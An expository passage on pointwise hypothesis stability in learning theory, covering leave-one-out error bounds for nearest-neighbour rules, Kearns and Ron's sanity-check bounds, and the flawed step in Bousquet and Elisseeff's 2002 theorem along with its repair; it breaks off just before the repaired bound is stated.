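# Pointwise Hypothesis Stability of L2-Regularised Empirical Risk Minimisation and the Generalisation Bounds It Gives

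## Training error, true error and the L2 penalty

In statistical learning theory, pointwise hypothesis stability measures how much a trained model depends on any single training example. It is the average change in the model's error on an example when the model is retrained without that example. A model's error on its training examples is easy to compute, but it is usually lower than the error on new examples, which matters more and can't be computed exactly. An L2 penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows with the squared distance of the model's parameters from a reference point. When the loss is convex and not too steep, the penalty keeps the effect of any one example small, which limits how far apart the two errors are likely to be.

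### Three coin flips and a straight line

Suppose we have three examples with inputs x = −1, 0 and 1, and a fair coin toss decides each target y: +1 for heads, −1 for tails. The tosses come up tails, heads, heads, so the data are (−1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Since y has mean 0 whatever x is, the best prediction for any x is 0, and its average squared error is 1.

Least squares fits a line a + bx by choosing a and b to minimise the average squared error on the three points. This gives a = 1/3 and b = 1, with an average squared error of 0.22. On fresh coin flips, with x equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the same line has an average squared error of 1 + a² + (2/3)b² = 1.78. Always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1 in both cases, so the line is better by a factor of 4.5 on the three points but 78% worse on fresh flips.

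Next, add a² + b² to the quantity to minimise. This is an L2 penalty of strength λ = 1, and it shrinks both numbers:

| | a | b | Training error | True error | Gap | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 3.00 |
| λ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The penalised line fits the training data worse than the unpenalised line, but it better predicts points left out of the fit. The last column gives the error from deleting each point in turn, refitting the line, and testing it on the deleted point.

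This example favours the penalty because 0 is the right value for both parameters. If the targets had followed the line y = 3x exactly, the same penalty would have cut the slope from 3 to 1.2 and raised the true error from 0 to 2.16. The penalty does reliably damp the influence of noise. Over the eight possible outcomes of the three flips, the least-squares slope is −1, 0 or 1, while the penalised slope is −0.4, 0 or 0.4. scikit-learn's *Ordinary Least Squares and Ridge Regression Variance* shows with plots that, when the points are few, noise swings the ordinary slope widely and the penalised slope much less.

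Large models can also fit random labels. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an experiment in which a neural network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, with random labels in place of the true ones. The training loss still went to zero, but the error on new images was 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

### The errors, defined

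*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002), whose definition of pointwise hypothesis stability later work builds on, sets out the quantities in the table for any learning procedure. A sample S consists of n independent examples z₁, …, zₙ from one unknown distribution, where each z is a pair (x, y). A model has a vector w of d parameters, and w(S) denotes the parameters that training on S produces. The loss ℓ(w; z) is a non-negative number that grows as the model does worse on z, and M denotes an upper bound on it where one exists.

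The true error, or risk, is the expected loss on a fresh example:

R(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)]

The training error, or empirical risk, is the average loss on the sample:

R_emp(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; z_i)

The generalisation gap is R(w(S)) − R_emp(w(S)), so a positive gap means the training error is lower than the true error. In the coin example, R has a formula only because the coin is known to be fair. With real data the distribution is unknown, so any statement about R has to be derived mathematically from the sample.

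The bias comes from using the same data to choose the parameters and to measure their error. As Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the gap between training and true error averages zero over samples for parameters fixed beforehand, but not for parameters chosen using the same sample. In the coin example, if the line y = x is fixed in advance, its training error averages 5/3 over the eight outcomes, which is also its true error. The least-squares line also has an average true error of 5/3, but its training error averages only 1/3.

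Leave-one-out error avoids the double use. Let S∖i be the sample without z_i. Then

R_loo = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w(S∖i); z_i)

so each example tests a model whose training did not include it. Averaged over samples, this equals the true error of a model with n − 1 training examples, and for that reason Bousquet and Elisseeff call it almost unbiased. With n = 3 the "almost" is a large concession. Deleting (1, 1) leaves a line through the other two points with slope 2, which predicts 3 at x = 1 and has a squared error of 4. That is how the unpenalised fit gets a leave-one-out error of 3.00 when its true error is 1.78. The two estimates, training error and leave-one-out error, come close together for procedures that react little to the loss of one example, and in the table they are much closer with the penalty than without it.

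### The penalty

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing w to make R_emp as small as possible, as the least-squares line does. Regularised empirical risk minimisation adds a penalty and minimises

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; z_i) + λ‖w − w0‖²

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w0 is a reference point. When we remove an example from the sample, we keep the factor 1/n instead of changing it to 1/(n − 1). Only one term of F_S then changes, which simplifies the algebra. The penalised leave-one-out error in the table uses this convention.

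When w0 = 0, the penalty discourages large parameters. Hardt and Recht note that it is called L2 regularisation, weight decay or Tikhonov regularisation, depending on the field. For a linear model with squared loss, the whole procedure is called ridge regression. Hardt and Recht write the penalty as (μ/2)‖w‖², so the constants in their bounds differ by factors of two from those for λ‖w‖².

The other common choice of w0 is a pretrained model, meaning the parameters of a network after training on other, usually much larger, data. The penalty then grows with the distance from those parameters. For a one-parameter example, let the training loss be (w − 3)² and λ = 1. With w0 = 0 the minimiser of the penalised loss is 1.5, halfway between 0 and 3. With w0 = 2.8 it is 2.9, so a penalty of the same strength barely raises the training loss when w0 is already close to 3.

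A model can predict well without the L2 penalty. For an image network with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images, Hardt and Recht give test accuracies of 89.05% with the penalty and 89.31% without it when the training images were randomly cropped. Without cropping, the accuracies were 86.03% with the penalty and 85.75% without it. Training accuracy was 100% in all four runs. A theory based on the penalty therefore explains one way to secure generalisation, but at least in this network, generalisation came mostly from other mechanisms.

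### Steepness and curvature

How much one example can move the minimiser of F_S depends on the shape of the loss as a function of w.

A loss is Lipschitz with constant ρ if moving the parameters a distance t changes the loss by at most ρt. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives one-dimensional examples. The function |u| is Lipschitz with ρ = 1, and so is log(1 + eᵘ), whose slope lies between 0 and 1. The function u² is not Lipschitz on the whole line for any ρ, since it gets steeper without limit, but it is Lipschitz with constant ρ where |u| ≤ ρ/2. Squared loss, as in the coin example, therefore satisfies a Lipschitz assumption only if the parameters and the data are bounded.

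A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. For a twice-differentiable function of one variable, this means the second derivative is never negative. All three functions above are convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, but there may be no minimum (log(1 + eᵘ) keeps falling as u goes to −∞) or a flat stretch of minima.

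Strong convexity rules out both. A function f is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if the line between any two points u and v clears the graph by at least (μ/2)α(1 − α)‖v − u‖² at the fraction α of the way along. If u is the minimiser, it follows that

f(v) − f(u) ≥ (μ/2)‖v − u‖²

for every v. Moving away from the minimum therefore has a cost that grows at least quadratically. The one-dimensional case is λw², for which μ = 2λ and the inequality holds with equality: at v the function has risen by exactly λv². As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show, adding a convex function to a strongly convex one preserves the constant. So if the loss is convex, F_S is strongly convex with constant at least 2λ, whatever the data. For example, log(1 + eᵘ) + λu² has exactly one minimum.

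The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of a function of several parameters. With one parameter it is the second derivative, so the loss (wx − y)² has Hessian 2x², and an example with a large x constrains w more than one with a small x. With several parameters, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions, and the smallest is the curvature in the flattest direction. Λ_min denotes the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss without the penalty. For the three coin flips, the curvature is 2 in the direction of the intercept a and 4/3 in the direction of the slope b, so Λ_min = 4/3. The penalty adds 2λ to every eigenvalue, so with λ = 1 they become 4 and 10/3.

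*Chapter 12*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, states that a function with continuous second derivatives is strongly convex with constant μ exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least μ at every w. The loss on the coin data therefore has μ = 4/3 even without the penalty, which is possible because there are more examples than parameters. If we keep only the example (0, 1), the slope b has no effect on the loss, so Λ_min = 0. The same happens in any linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the penalty's 2λ is the only curvature in the flattest direction. For neural networks the loss is not convex. Its Hessian varies from place to place and can have negative eigenvalues, and the Hessian at one point does not bound the curvature far away.

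### On average, or with probability 1 − δ

The generalisation gap depends on the random sample, so a bound can limit either its expected value or its value on most samples. With the three inputs fixed, flipping the coins again gives eight equally likely outcomes. The least-squares line has a gap of 2 in two of them, 14/9 (about 1.56) in four and 2/9 in two, so the expected gap is 4/3. A bound on the expected gap limits only this average, so the gap can still be much larger on a quarter of samples. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ limits the gap on all but a fraction δ of samples. In this example, the gap is at most 14/9 with probability 3/4, which corresponds to δ = 1/4. Someone with a single data set would usually prefer a high-probability bound.

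Chebyshev's inequality turns an average into a statement of the second kind. A random quantity whose square is small on average can only rarely be large. In the form that Bousquet and Elisseeff use in *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, an earlier conference paper, it reads

P(|X| ≥ ε) ≤ E[X²]/ε²

for any random variable X and any ε > 0. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the version that appears in generalisation bounds: with probability at least 1 − δ, |X| is at most √(E[X²]/δ). For the coin gap E[X²] = 20/9, so the inequality puts the probability of a gap of 2 or more at no higher than 5/9. The actual probability is 1/4. Looseness of this sort is normal, because the inequality uses nothing about X except one average.

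The Chebyshev bound grows quickly as δ shrinks: going from δ = 0.1 to δ = 0.001 multiplies it by 10. For a single model fixed in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much tighter bound when δ is small. Hardt and Recht show that the true error then exceeds the training error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ. The same change in δ multiplies this bound by only about 1.7.

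### The class of models and the algorithm

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to w(S), because w(S) depends on the sample. For a long time, the standard solution was to require training error and true error to be close for every model in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. The guarantee then covers whichever model training selects. Bousquet and Elisseeff explain that the theory developed around plain empirical risk minimisation, and since nobody knows in advance where the minimum will fall, it seemed necessary to control the gap everywhere. The resulting bound depends on how rich the class is, often through its VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), and not on how the procedure searches the class. A neural network trained with weight decay and the same network trained without it therefore get the same bound,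 though they may perform differently, and so do the two lines through the coin flips. Studying the algorithm instead means bounding P(|R_emp(w(S)) − R(w(S))| > ε) for the one model that a particular procedure returns. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the zero function needs no class-wide guarantee, however large its class.

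## 1978–1999: leaving one example out to estimate the error

Stability was first used in learning theory to analyse nearest-neighbour rules, which uniform convergence cannot handle. The k-nearest-neighbour rule stores the training sample and labels a new input by majority vote among the k closest stored inputs. With k = 1, the rule reproduces any labelling of any set of distinct points, so its VC dimension is infinite, and so is every bound that grows with VC dimension. Stability avoids this problem because, as *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) notes, it is a property of the learning rule and not of the hypothesis class.

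The training error doesn't help either. Each training input is its own nearest neighbour, so the one-nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error even if the labels are coin flips and the true error is 1/2.

An easy way to estimate a rule's error is to test it on m fresh examples. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the estimate's deviation from the true error with high probability, whatever the distribution. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, pointed out that people rarely have m spare examples, and that anyone who did would add them to the training sample. They wanted an estimate computed from the training sample alone, with a guarantee that holds for every distribution, and leave-one-out error was the natural candidate.

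### What deletion has to do with it

Leave-one-out error is an average of n pass-or-fail tests. The tests aren't independent, since any two of the n models share n − 2 training examples. If they were independent, the average would typically be within about 1/√n of the true error.

Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved that the 1/√n intuition is nevertheless right for k-local rules, meaning rules whose prediction depends only on the k training examples closest to the input. The mean-square difference between R_loo and R is at most A/n, where A depends only on k and the number of classes. A second paper from 1979, Devroye and Wagner's *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, contains a more general lemma. For any classification rule that ignores the order of its training examples,

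E[(R_loo − R)²] ≤ 1/(2n) + 3 P(deleting one example changes the prediction at a fresh x)

The result is older than these papers. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces it to Devroye's PhD thesis and an earlier technical report he wrote with Wagner, his advisor.

The proof starts by expanding the square into E[R_loo²] − 2E[R_loo R] + E[R²]. Apart from a term of order 1/n, which comes from pairing each test with itself, each expectation is the probability that two tests both fail. The three pairs of tests differ only in whether the training sample includes one or two particular examples. If deletion never changed a prediction, the three probabilities would be equal, and their weights of 1, −2 and 1 would make them cancel. Otherwise, their weighted sum is at most a small multiple of the probability that deletion changes a prediction.

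The quantity that controls the bound later got the name hypothesis stability. In the form that Bousquet and Elisseeff use, a learning procedure has hypothesis stability β if, for every i,

E[|ℓ(w(S); z) − ℓ(w(S∖i); z)|] ≤ β

where z is a fresh example and the expectation runs over both S and z. For nearest neighbours, w(S) is the stored sample itself. With the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the loss can change only if the prediction does, so β is at most the probability in the lemma.

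### The nearest-neighbour proof

Suppose we predict with the single nearest neighbour, inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the three training inputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Each training input's cell is the set of points closer to it than to the other two, so the cells are the intervals from 0 to 0.35, from 0.35 to 0.7, and from 0.7 to 1. If we delete the example at 0.5, a new input x outside the middle cell keeps its nearest neighbour and therefore its prediction. The prediction can change only if x falls in the middle cell, which has probability 0.35.

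Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, give the general argument. Let v_i be the cell of example i. Deleting that example changes the loss at a fresh point by at most 1, and only inside v_i, so the expected change is at most E[P(v_i)]. The n cells cover the whole space without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, so no cell has a larger expected probability than any other. Each one is therefore 1/n, and the one-neighbour rule has hypothesis stability of at most 1/n for every distribution. (Ties in distance need a random tie-break, or else the rule depends on the order of the examples.)

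The bound is often loose. If the examples at 0.2 and 0.5 have the same label and the one at 0.9 has the other, then deleting the example at 0.5 changes predictions only between 0.55 and 0.7. That interval has probability 0.15, less than half the probability of the cell.

In *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) give a two-line argument for the k-nearest-neighbour rule. Deleting an example can change the prediction at x only if that example is one of the k nearest to x. All n examples are equally likely to be among those k, so the probability that the deleted one is among them is k/n. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a book on attaching error guarantees to predictions, uses the same argument to show that k-nearest-neighbour regression is stable.

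With k = 1 and n = 1,000, the lemma bounds the mean-square difference by 0.0035, which has a square root of 0.059. By Chebyshev's inequality, the leave-one-out error is then within 0.26 of the true error with probability 95%. This guarantee is much weaker than the 0.043 that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 1,000 fresh test examples, but it needs no fresh examples.

### A sharper bound for votes

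The k/n bound counts every deletion of a voter as a changed prediction, but most votes aren't close enough for one voter to matter. Devroye and Wagner used this to improve the bound when there are two classes. Deleting an example removes one voter and brings in the (k+1)th nearest neighbour instead. For odd k, the outcome can flip only if the margin was a single vote. Such a margin is likeliest when the neighbours' labels behave like fair coin flips, and even then its probability is at most about 4/√(2πk). Whether the deleted example was among the voters is independent of how the vote split, so we can multiply:

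(k/n) · 4/√(2πk) = (4/n)√(k/(2π))

This bound is smaller than k/n for k ≥ 3. With k = 25 and n = 1,000, it is 0.008 instead of 0.025. *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk of the k-Nearest Neighbor* (2015) restates the bound for deleting several examples at once, which multiplies it by the number deleted.

The improved bound still grows with k, which Bousquet and Elisseeff found counter-intuitive, since a larger vote ought to be more robust to noise. It grows because it must hold for every distribution, including those where the labels near x are close to coin flips. There, increasing k raises the chance that the removed example is among the voters faster than it lowers the chance of a one-vote margin. If 90% of the labels near x agree, the chance of a one-vote margin falls exponentially with k, and the rule becomes more stable.

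### How often the estimate fails

Chebyshev's inequality gives failure probabilities that fall only as 1/n. Devroye and Wagner also proved an exponential bound for k-local rules:

P(|R_loo − R| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−nε²/18) + 6e^(−nε³/(108k(γ+2)))

Here γ is the largest number of distinct points that can share one nearest neighbour, which is 2 on a line and 6 in a plane. For a one-nearest-neighbour rule with inputs on a line, estimating the error to within 0.1 with probability 95% requires 7,000 examples under the Chebyshev bound and about 2.1 million under the exponential bound. The exponential bound requires fewer examples only for failure probabilities below roughly one in 14,000.

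For rules that aren't local, no such bound is possible in general. In an example from Devroye and Wagner, the labels are fair coin flips and the rule predicts the majority label of the whole sample, so its true error is always 1/2. If n is even and the sample contains exactly n/2 of each label, deleting any example leaves its label in the minority. The rule then gets every deleted example wrong, and the leave-one-out error is 1. With n = 100 this happens in 8% of samples, and the probability falls only as 1/√n. The training error on those samples is exactly 1/2, the same as the true error.

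### Kearns and Ron's sanity check

By the 1990s, theoretical results supported using leave-one-out error for nearest neighbours and training error for classes of finite VC dimension, but practitioners used leave-one-out for everything. Nobody had ruled out that its estimates might be arbitrarily bad for ordinary algorithms that minimise training error. In *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, Kearns and Ron (1999) set out to prove that leave-one-out error is at least not much worse an estimate than training error, a guarantee they called a sanity-check bound.

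Hypothesis stability, a name they introduced, was too demanding for this purpose. Suppose a class contains one classifier that is wrong on 20% of inputs and another that is wrong on a different 20.1%. Unless the sample is large, a single example can tip the choice between them. When it does, the prediction changes on about 40% of inputs, but the true error changes by only 0.1 percentage points. Kearns and Ron therefore defined error stability, which requires only that

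|R(w(S)) − R(w(S∖i))| < β₂

except with probability β₁. The predictions may change completely as long as the true error stays about the same.

Their proof for empirical risk minimisation under the 0–1 loss combines three facts. Write V for the VC dimension of the class.

The first is error stability. Under uniform convergence, the true error of the chosen model is close to the best in the class whether or not we delete an example, so deleting one can change the true error only slightly.

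Second, the leave-one-out error is never lower than the training error. Suppose the model trained on the full sample gets z_i wrong, but the model trained without z_i gets it right. The second model makes no more errors than the first on the other n − 1 examples, since it minimises the errors there. It would then make fewer errors than the first on the full sample, which is impossible because the first model minimises those. So every training error is also a leave-one-out error. Since training error is close to true error for every model in the class, leave-one-out error can't be far below the true error.

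Third, the leave-one-out error equals, on average, the true error of a predictor trained on n − 1 examples instead of n. An estimate that is right on average and never falls far below the true value can't often be far above it.

Together these give, with probability 1 − δ,

|R_loo − R| ≤ (8/δ) √((V + 1)(ln(9n/V) + 2)/n)

The corresponding bound for training error is 2√((V(ln(2n/V) + 1) + ln(9/δ))/n). Both bounds shrink at nearly the same rate in n, which is the sense in which leave-one-out passes the check. With V = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.1, the bound for training error is 0.067 and the bound for leave-one-out error is 3.07, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing the leave-one-out bound below 1 takes about 1.1 million examples. Much of the difference arises because the leave-one-out bound grows with 1/δ, while the training error bound depends on δ only through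 a logarithm. The coin-flip example shows that the 1/δ dependence is unavoidable in general. Kearns and Ron stressed that they aimed to describe the qualitative behaviour.

They also showed that some error stability is necessary. If deleting an example often changes the true error substantially, leave-one-out error must sometimes be substantially wrong. But error stability isn't sufficient, even for a class with a small VC dimension. In their counterexample, the inputs are drawn uniformly from the numbers 0 to N − 1, where N is even, and the correct label is always 0. The classifier h_t labels x as 1 if (t + x) mod N is less than N/2. Every h_t is wrong on half of the inputs, so any way of choosing t has perfect error stability. The algorithm sets t to the sum of the training inputs. Deleting x_i subtracts it from the sum, and testing on x_i adds it back, so all n tests have the same outcome.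 The leave-one-out error is therefore always 0 or 1, while the true error is 1/2.

### What the early results left out

None of these results usefully covered regularised empirical risk minimisation. The nearest-neighbour argument depends on each example affecting only nearby predictions, whereas deleting one example shifts the minimiser w of F_S and can change every prediction. Kearns and Ron came closest, with a sanity-check bound for least squares over linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ B for a constant B. But their bound grows with the number of parameters, and it comes from uniform convergence, so the restriction on w doesn't make the fit more stable.

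The results were also mainly about leave-one-out error, which takes n extra training runs to compute unless a shortcut exists, as it does for least squares. For k nearest neighbours with two classes, Devroye and Wagner also bounded the mean squared difference between training error and true error. Their bound is twice the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate plus 8/√(2πk). For k = 100 the second term alone is 0.32, and the squared difference can't exceed 1, so k has to be in the thousands before the bound is very useful.

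As Bousquet and Elisseeff explain, the extra term comes from the change in loss at the deleted example, which they named pointwise hypothesis stability. Hypothesis stability does not bound this change. With the one-nearest-neighbour rule and labels set by fair coin flips, the loss at z_i is 0 when z_i is in the sample and averages 1/2 when it is not. The average change is therefore 1/2 at the deleted example, whatever the sample size, but at most 1/n at a fresh example.

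## 2002–2005: the bound from pointwise hypothesis stability, and its correction

In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff derived a bound on the true error from pointwise hypothesis stability. People still use the bound, but one line of the proof is wrong. A learning procedure can meet the theorem's condition perfectly and still have a training error of 0 and a true error of 1. Adding one term corrects the bound, and for the L2-regularised learners that most readers care about, the final formula does not change.

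### Two ways to measure one deletion

Write ℓ(S; z) for ℓ(w(S); z), the loss at z of the model trained on S, and β₁ for hypothesis stability, which bounds the average change in loss at a fresh example. A procedure has pointwise hypothesis stability β₂ if, for every i,

E|ℓ(S; z_i) − ℓ(S∖i; z_i)| ≤ β₂

The definitions of β₁ and β₂ differ only in where we measure the loss. β₁ uses a test example that neither model was trained on, while β₂ uses the deleted point, which is in the training set of only the model trained on S. For the three coin flips and the straight line, the average change at the deleted point is 2.78 without the penalty (the leave-one-out error of 3.00 minus the training error of 0.22) and 0.49 with λ = 1. β₂ bounds the average of such changes over all samples.

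The results below also assume that the procedure is deterministic, that its output does not depend on the order of the examples, and that the loss lies between 0 and M.

### The expected gap is the effect of a replacement

Let S^i be the sample S with z_i replaced by a fresh example z_i′. Bousquet and Elisseeff's Lemma 7 states that for every i,

E[R − R_emp] = E[ℓ(S; z_i′) − ℓ(S^i; z_i′)]

This is an equality and needs no stability assumption. The proof only renames variables. The expected true error is E[ℓ(S; z_i′)], because z_i′ is a fresh example for a model trained on S. The expected training error is E[ℓ(S; z_i)], because the order of the examples does not matter, so all n terms of the average have the same expectation. Both ℓ(S; z_i) and ℓ(S^i; z_i′) are the loss of a model trained on n independent examples and tested on one of them, so they have the same expectation. Subtracting the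 expected training error from the expected true error gives the lemma.

The coin example illustrates the lemma. Its inputs are fixed at −1, 0 and 1, so replacing an example means tossing the coin again at one input. If the new toss at x = 1 differs from the old one, y changes by 2 and the least-squares prediction there moves by 5/3, which is 5/6 of the change. The fraction is also 5/6 at x = −1, but only 1/3 at x = 0. If the fraction is h, the expected change in squared loss is 2h. The average of 2h over the three inputs is 4/3, which equals the expected gap of the least-squares line. With λ = 1 the fractions fall to 11/30, 1/6 and 11/30, and the expected gap falls to 0.6.

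The lemma suggests a second version of pointwise hypothesis stability, in which we replace the example instead of removing it. Let β_rep be a bound on this change:

E|ℓ(S; z_i) − ℓ(S^i; z_i)| ≤ β_rep

Lemma 7, with z_i and z_i′ swapped, bounds the expected gap by β_rep. Both training sets now have n examples, whereas removal leaves one of them with n − 1. The problem with the 2002 theorem comes entirely from that difference.

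### From the expected gap to the squared gap

For a guarantee that holds on most samples, Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the expected square of the gap. Their Lemma 9 extends Devroye and Wagner's argument for the leave-one-out error to the training error and to losses other than 0–1:

E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ M²/(2n) + 3M · E|ℓ(S; z_i) − ℓ(S^i; z_i)|

so the right-hand side is at most M²/(2n) + 3Mβ_rep.

The proof starts as Devroye and Wagner's does, by expanding the square. Let a, b, c and d be four independent examples. Every training set in the argument consists of the same n − 2 other examples plus two of these four, and ℓ(ab; c) is the loss at c of the model trained on those others plus a and b. Then

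E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ M²/(2n) + E[ℓ(ab; c) ℓ(ab; d)] − 2E[ℓ(ab; a) ℓ(ab; c)] + E[ℓ(ab; a) ℓ(ab; b)]

The three products come from E[R²], E[R · R_emp] and E[R_emp²], where the model has trained on none, one and both of the two test examples, respectively. The term M²/(2n) comes from R_emp², where each training example is also paired with itself. The surplus from those n pairs is at most (1/n) E[ℓ(ab; a)(M − ℓ(ab; b))], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the expectation by M²/2.

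If replacing an example never changed the loss at that example, the three products would cancel, as in Devroye and Wagner's proof. To see what happens otherwise, rename a as d in the middle product, which makes it E[ℓ(db; d) ℓ(db; c)]. The difference between the first product and this one is the expectation of

[ℓ(ab; d) − ℓ(db; d)] · ℓ(db; c) + [ℓ(ab; c) − ℓ(db; c)] · ℓ(ab; d)

The first bracket is a replacement of d by a, with the loss measured at d. Its average size is at most β_rep. The second bracket is more awkward, because c is in neither training set. The way around this is to bring c in and take it out again:

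ℓ(ab; c) − ℓ(db; c) = [ℓ(ab; c) − ℓ(cb; c)] + [ℓ(cb; c) − ℓ(db; c)]

Each new bracket compares a model trained on c with one that was not, and its absolute value is again at most β_rep on average. So this half of the sum is three brackets, each multiplied by a loss between 0 and M. The other half (the last product minus the middle one) gives three more brackets with the opposite signs. Bousquet and Elisseeff rename variables so that each bracket in one half matches one in the other. Each pair then becomes a bracket times the difference of two losses, which lies between −M and M. The total is therefore at most 3Mβ_rep, whereas bounding all six brackets separately would give 6Mβ_rep.

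Neither term in the lemma's bound can be made much smaller. A classifier that ignores its training data and is wrong on half of all inputs is perfectly stable, but its training error is an average of n fair coin flips. The expected squared gap between its training error and its true error is therefore 1/(4n), which is half of the lemma's M²/(2n) term when M = 1.

For the other term, suppose the correct label is always 0 and a rule normally predicts 0 everywhere. If any training input falls in a certain small interval, however, the rule predicts 0 on the training inputs and 1 everywhere else. Choose the interval so that this happens in 1% of samples. The gap is then 1 in 1% of samples and 0 in the rest, so the expected squared gap is 0.01. β_rep is also 0.01, since the loss at z_i is always 0 when the rule trains on z_i and is 1 in 1% of cases when it trains on a replacement. The lemma's bound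 is therefore 0.03 plus a term that vanishes as n grows. Because β_rep is an average, it can be the same for a small change on every sample as for a large change on a few. Uniform stability limits the change on every sample, and if it is γ, the expected squared gap is at most of order γ² + M²/n.

### The theorem of 2002

Chebyshev's inequality turns Lemma 9 into a statement about most samples. What remains is to express β_rep through β₂, the removal version that Bousquet and Elisseeff had defined. They took β_rep ≤ 2β₂, which makes the expected squared gap at most M²/(2n) + 6Mβ₂, and arrived at their Theorem 11. With probability at least 1 − δ,

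R ≤ R_emp + √((M² + 12Mnβ₂)/(2nδ))

The companion bound for the leave-one-out error replaces R_emp by R_loo and 12Mnβ₂ by 6Mnβ₁.

Take M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. If β₂ = 1/n, the formula puts the true error at most 0.114 above the training error. If β₂ = 0.01, it gives 1.10, which is uninformative because it exceeds M. For large n, the formula is below M only if β₂ is less than about Mδ/6. At 95% confidence, this means that removing a training example must change the loss on that example by less than 1% of the loss range, on average. If β₂ shrinks like 1/n, the bound on the gap between true and training error shrinks like 1/√n.

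### The line that fails

The step β_rep ≤ 2β₂ rests on going from S to S^i by way of S∖i. First we delete z_i, then we add z_i′. By the triangle inequality,

E|ℓ(S; z_i) − ℓ(S^i; z_i)| ≤ E|ℓ(S; z_i) − ℓ(S∖i; z_i)| + E|ℓ(S∖i; z_i) − ℓ(S^i; z_i)|

So far this is correct, and the first term on the right is at most β₂ by definition. Bousquet and Elisseeff also bounded the second term by β₂, but β₂ does not limit it. Neither S∖i nor S^i contains z_i, since S^i has z_i′ in its place, so z_i is a fresh example for both models. S^i is an ordinary sample of n examples, and S∖i is that sample with one example deleted. The second term is therefore β₁, the change in loss at a fresh example after one deletion.

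In *Statistical Learning*, a 2003 MIT memo revised in January 2004, Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues identify the faulty term and suggest bounding it by hypothesis stability. Tomaso Poggio co-wrote the memo, and Elisseeff and colleagues credit a 2004 paper by Poggio and colleagues with pointing out the mistake.

### Rules that break the original bound

The theorem itself is false, not only its proof, as a simple counterexample shows. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the correct label is always 0, and the loss is the 0–1 loss. Given n examples, the learning rule predicts 0 on the training inputs and 1 everywhere else. Given n − 1 examples, it predicts 0 everywhere.

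The loss at z_i is 0 when the rule trains on all n examples, because it has memorised z_i, and also 0 when we delete z_i, because the rule is then right everywhere. So β₂ = 0. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Theorem 11 implies that the true error exceeds the training error by at most 0.032 on 95% of samples. But the training error is 0 and the true error is 1 on every sample. Hypothesis stability reveals the problem, because deleting one example changes the loss at a fresh input from 1 to 0, so β₁ = 1.

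This rule treats a single sample size specially, but a counterexample from Mukherjee and colleagues has β₂ = 0 for every n. The labels are 1 and −1, and the correct label is always 1. On n examples the rule predicts (−1)ⁿ at the training inputs and the opposite label everywhere else. Deleting x_i changes the parity of n, which flips the rule's predictions everywhere except at x_i. There the prediction flips twice, once for the parity and once because x_i is no longer a training input, so it stays the same. When n is even, the rule is right on its training inputs and wrong on everything else, so the gap is 1. When n is odd, the reverse holds and the gap is −1.

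The alternation is not an accident. When β₂ is small, the expected training error on n examples is close to the expected true error on n − 1 examples, because both are expected losses at z_i and deleting z_i barely changes that loss. Hence

E[R_n − R_emp,n] ≤ β₂ + E[R_n] − E[R_{n−1}]

where the subscripts give the sample size. A large positive expected gap at n requires the true error to get worse with the nth example, and the true error can't keep getting worse, since it never exceeds M. For a procedure that predicts better with more data, β₂ alone does bound the expected gap.

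It still doesn't bound the gap on most samples. A counterexample adapted from Kearns and Ron shows this. Let inputs be uniform on [0, 1), let the correct label always be 0, and let t be the fractional part of the sum of the training inputs. At a training input, the rule predicts 1 if t < 1/2 and 0 otherwise. At any other input x, it predicts 1 if the fractional part of t + x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. As in the original, testing at a deleted input x_i adds it back to the sum, so the deletion doesn't change the prediction there and β₂ = 0. The true error is 1/2 for every sample. But all the training predictions depend on the same t, so the training error is 0 on half of the samples and 1 on the other half. The gap is therefore 1/2 on half of all samples, however large n is.

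This also shows that adding error stability, Kearns and Ron's condition that the true error barely changes, doesn't make the theorem true. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that adding a third condition, on the training error, does. If the loss at the deleted example, the true error and the training error all change little with high probability, then training error and true error are close for large n. The rule that adds up its inputs violates this third condition, because its training error jumps between 0 and 1 in half of all deletions.

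### The repaired bound

Bounding each term of the triangle inequality by the right quantity gives β_rep ≤ β₁ + β₂. Put this into Lemma 9, and the expected squared gap is at most M²/(2n) + 3M(β₁ + β₂). By Chebyshev's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

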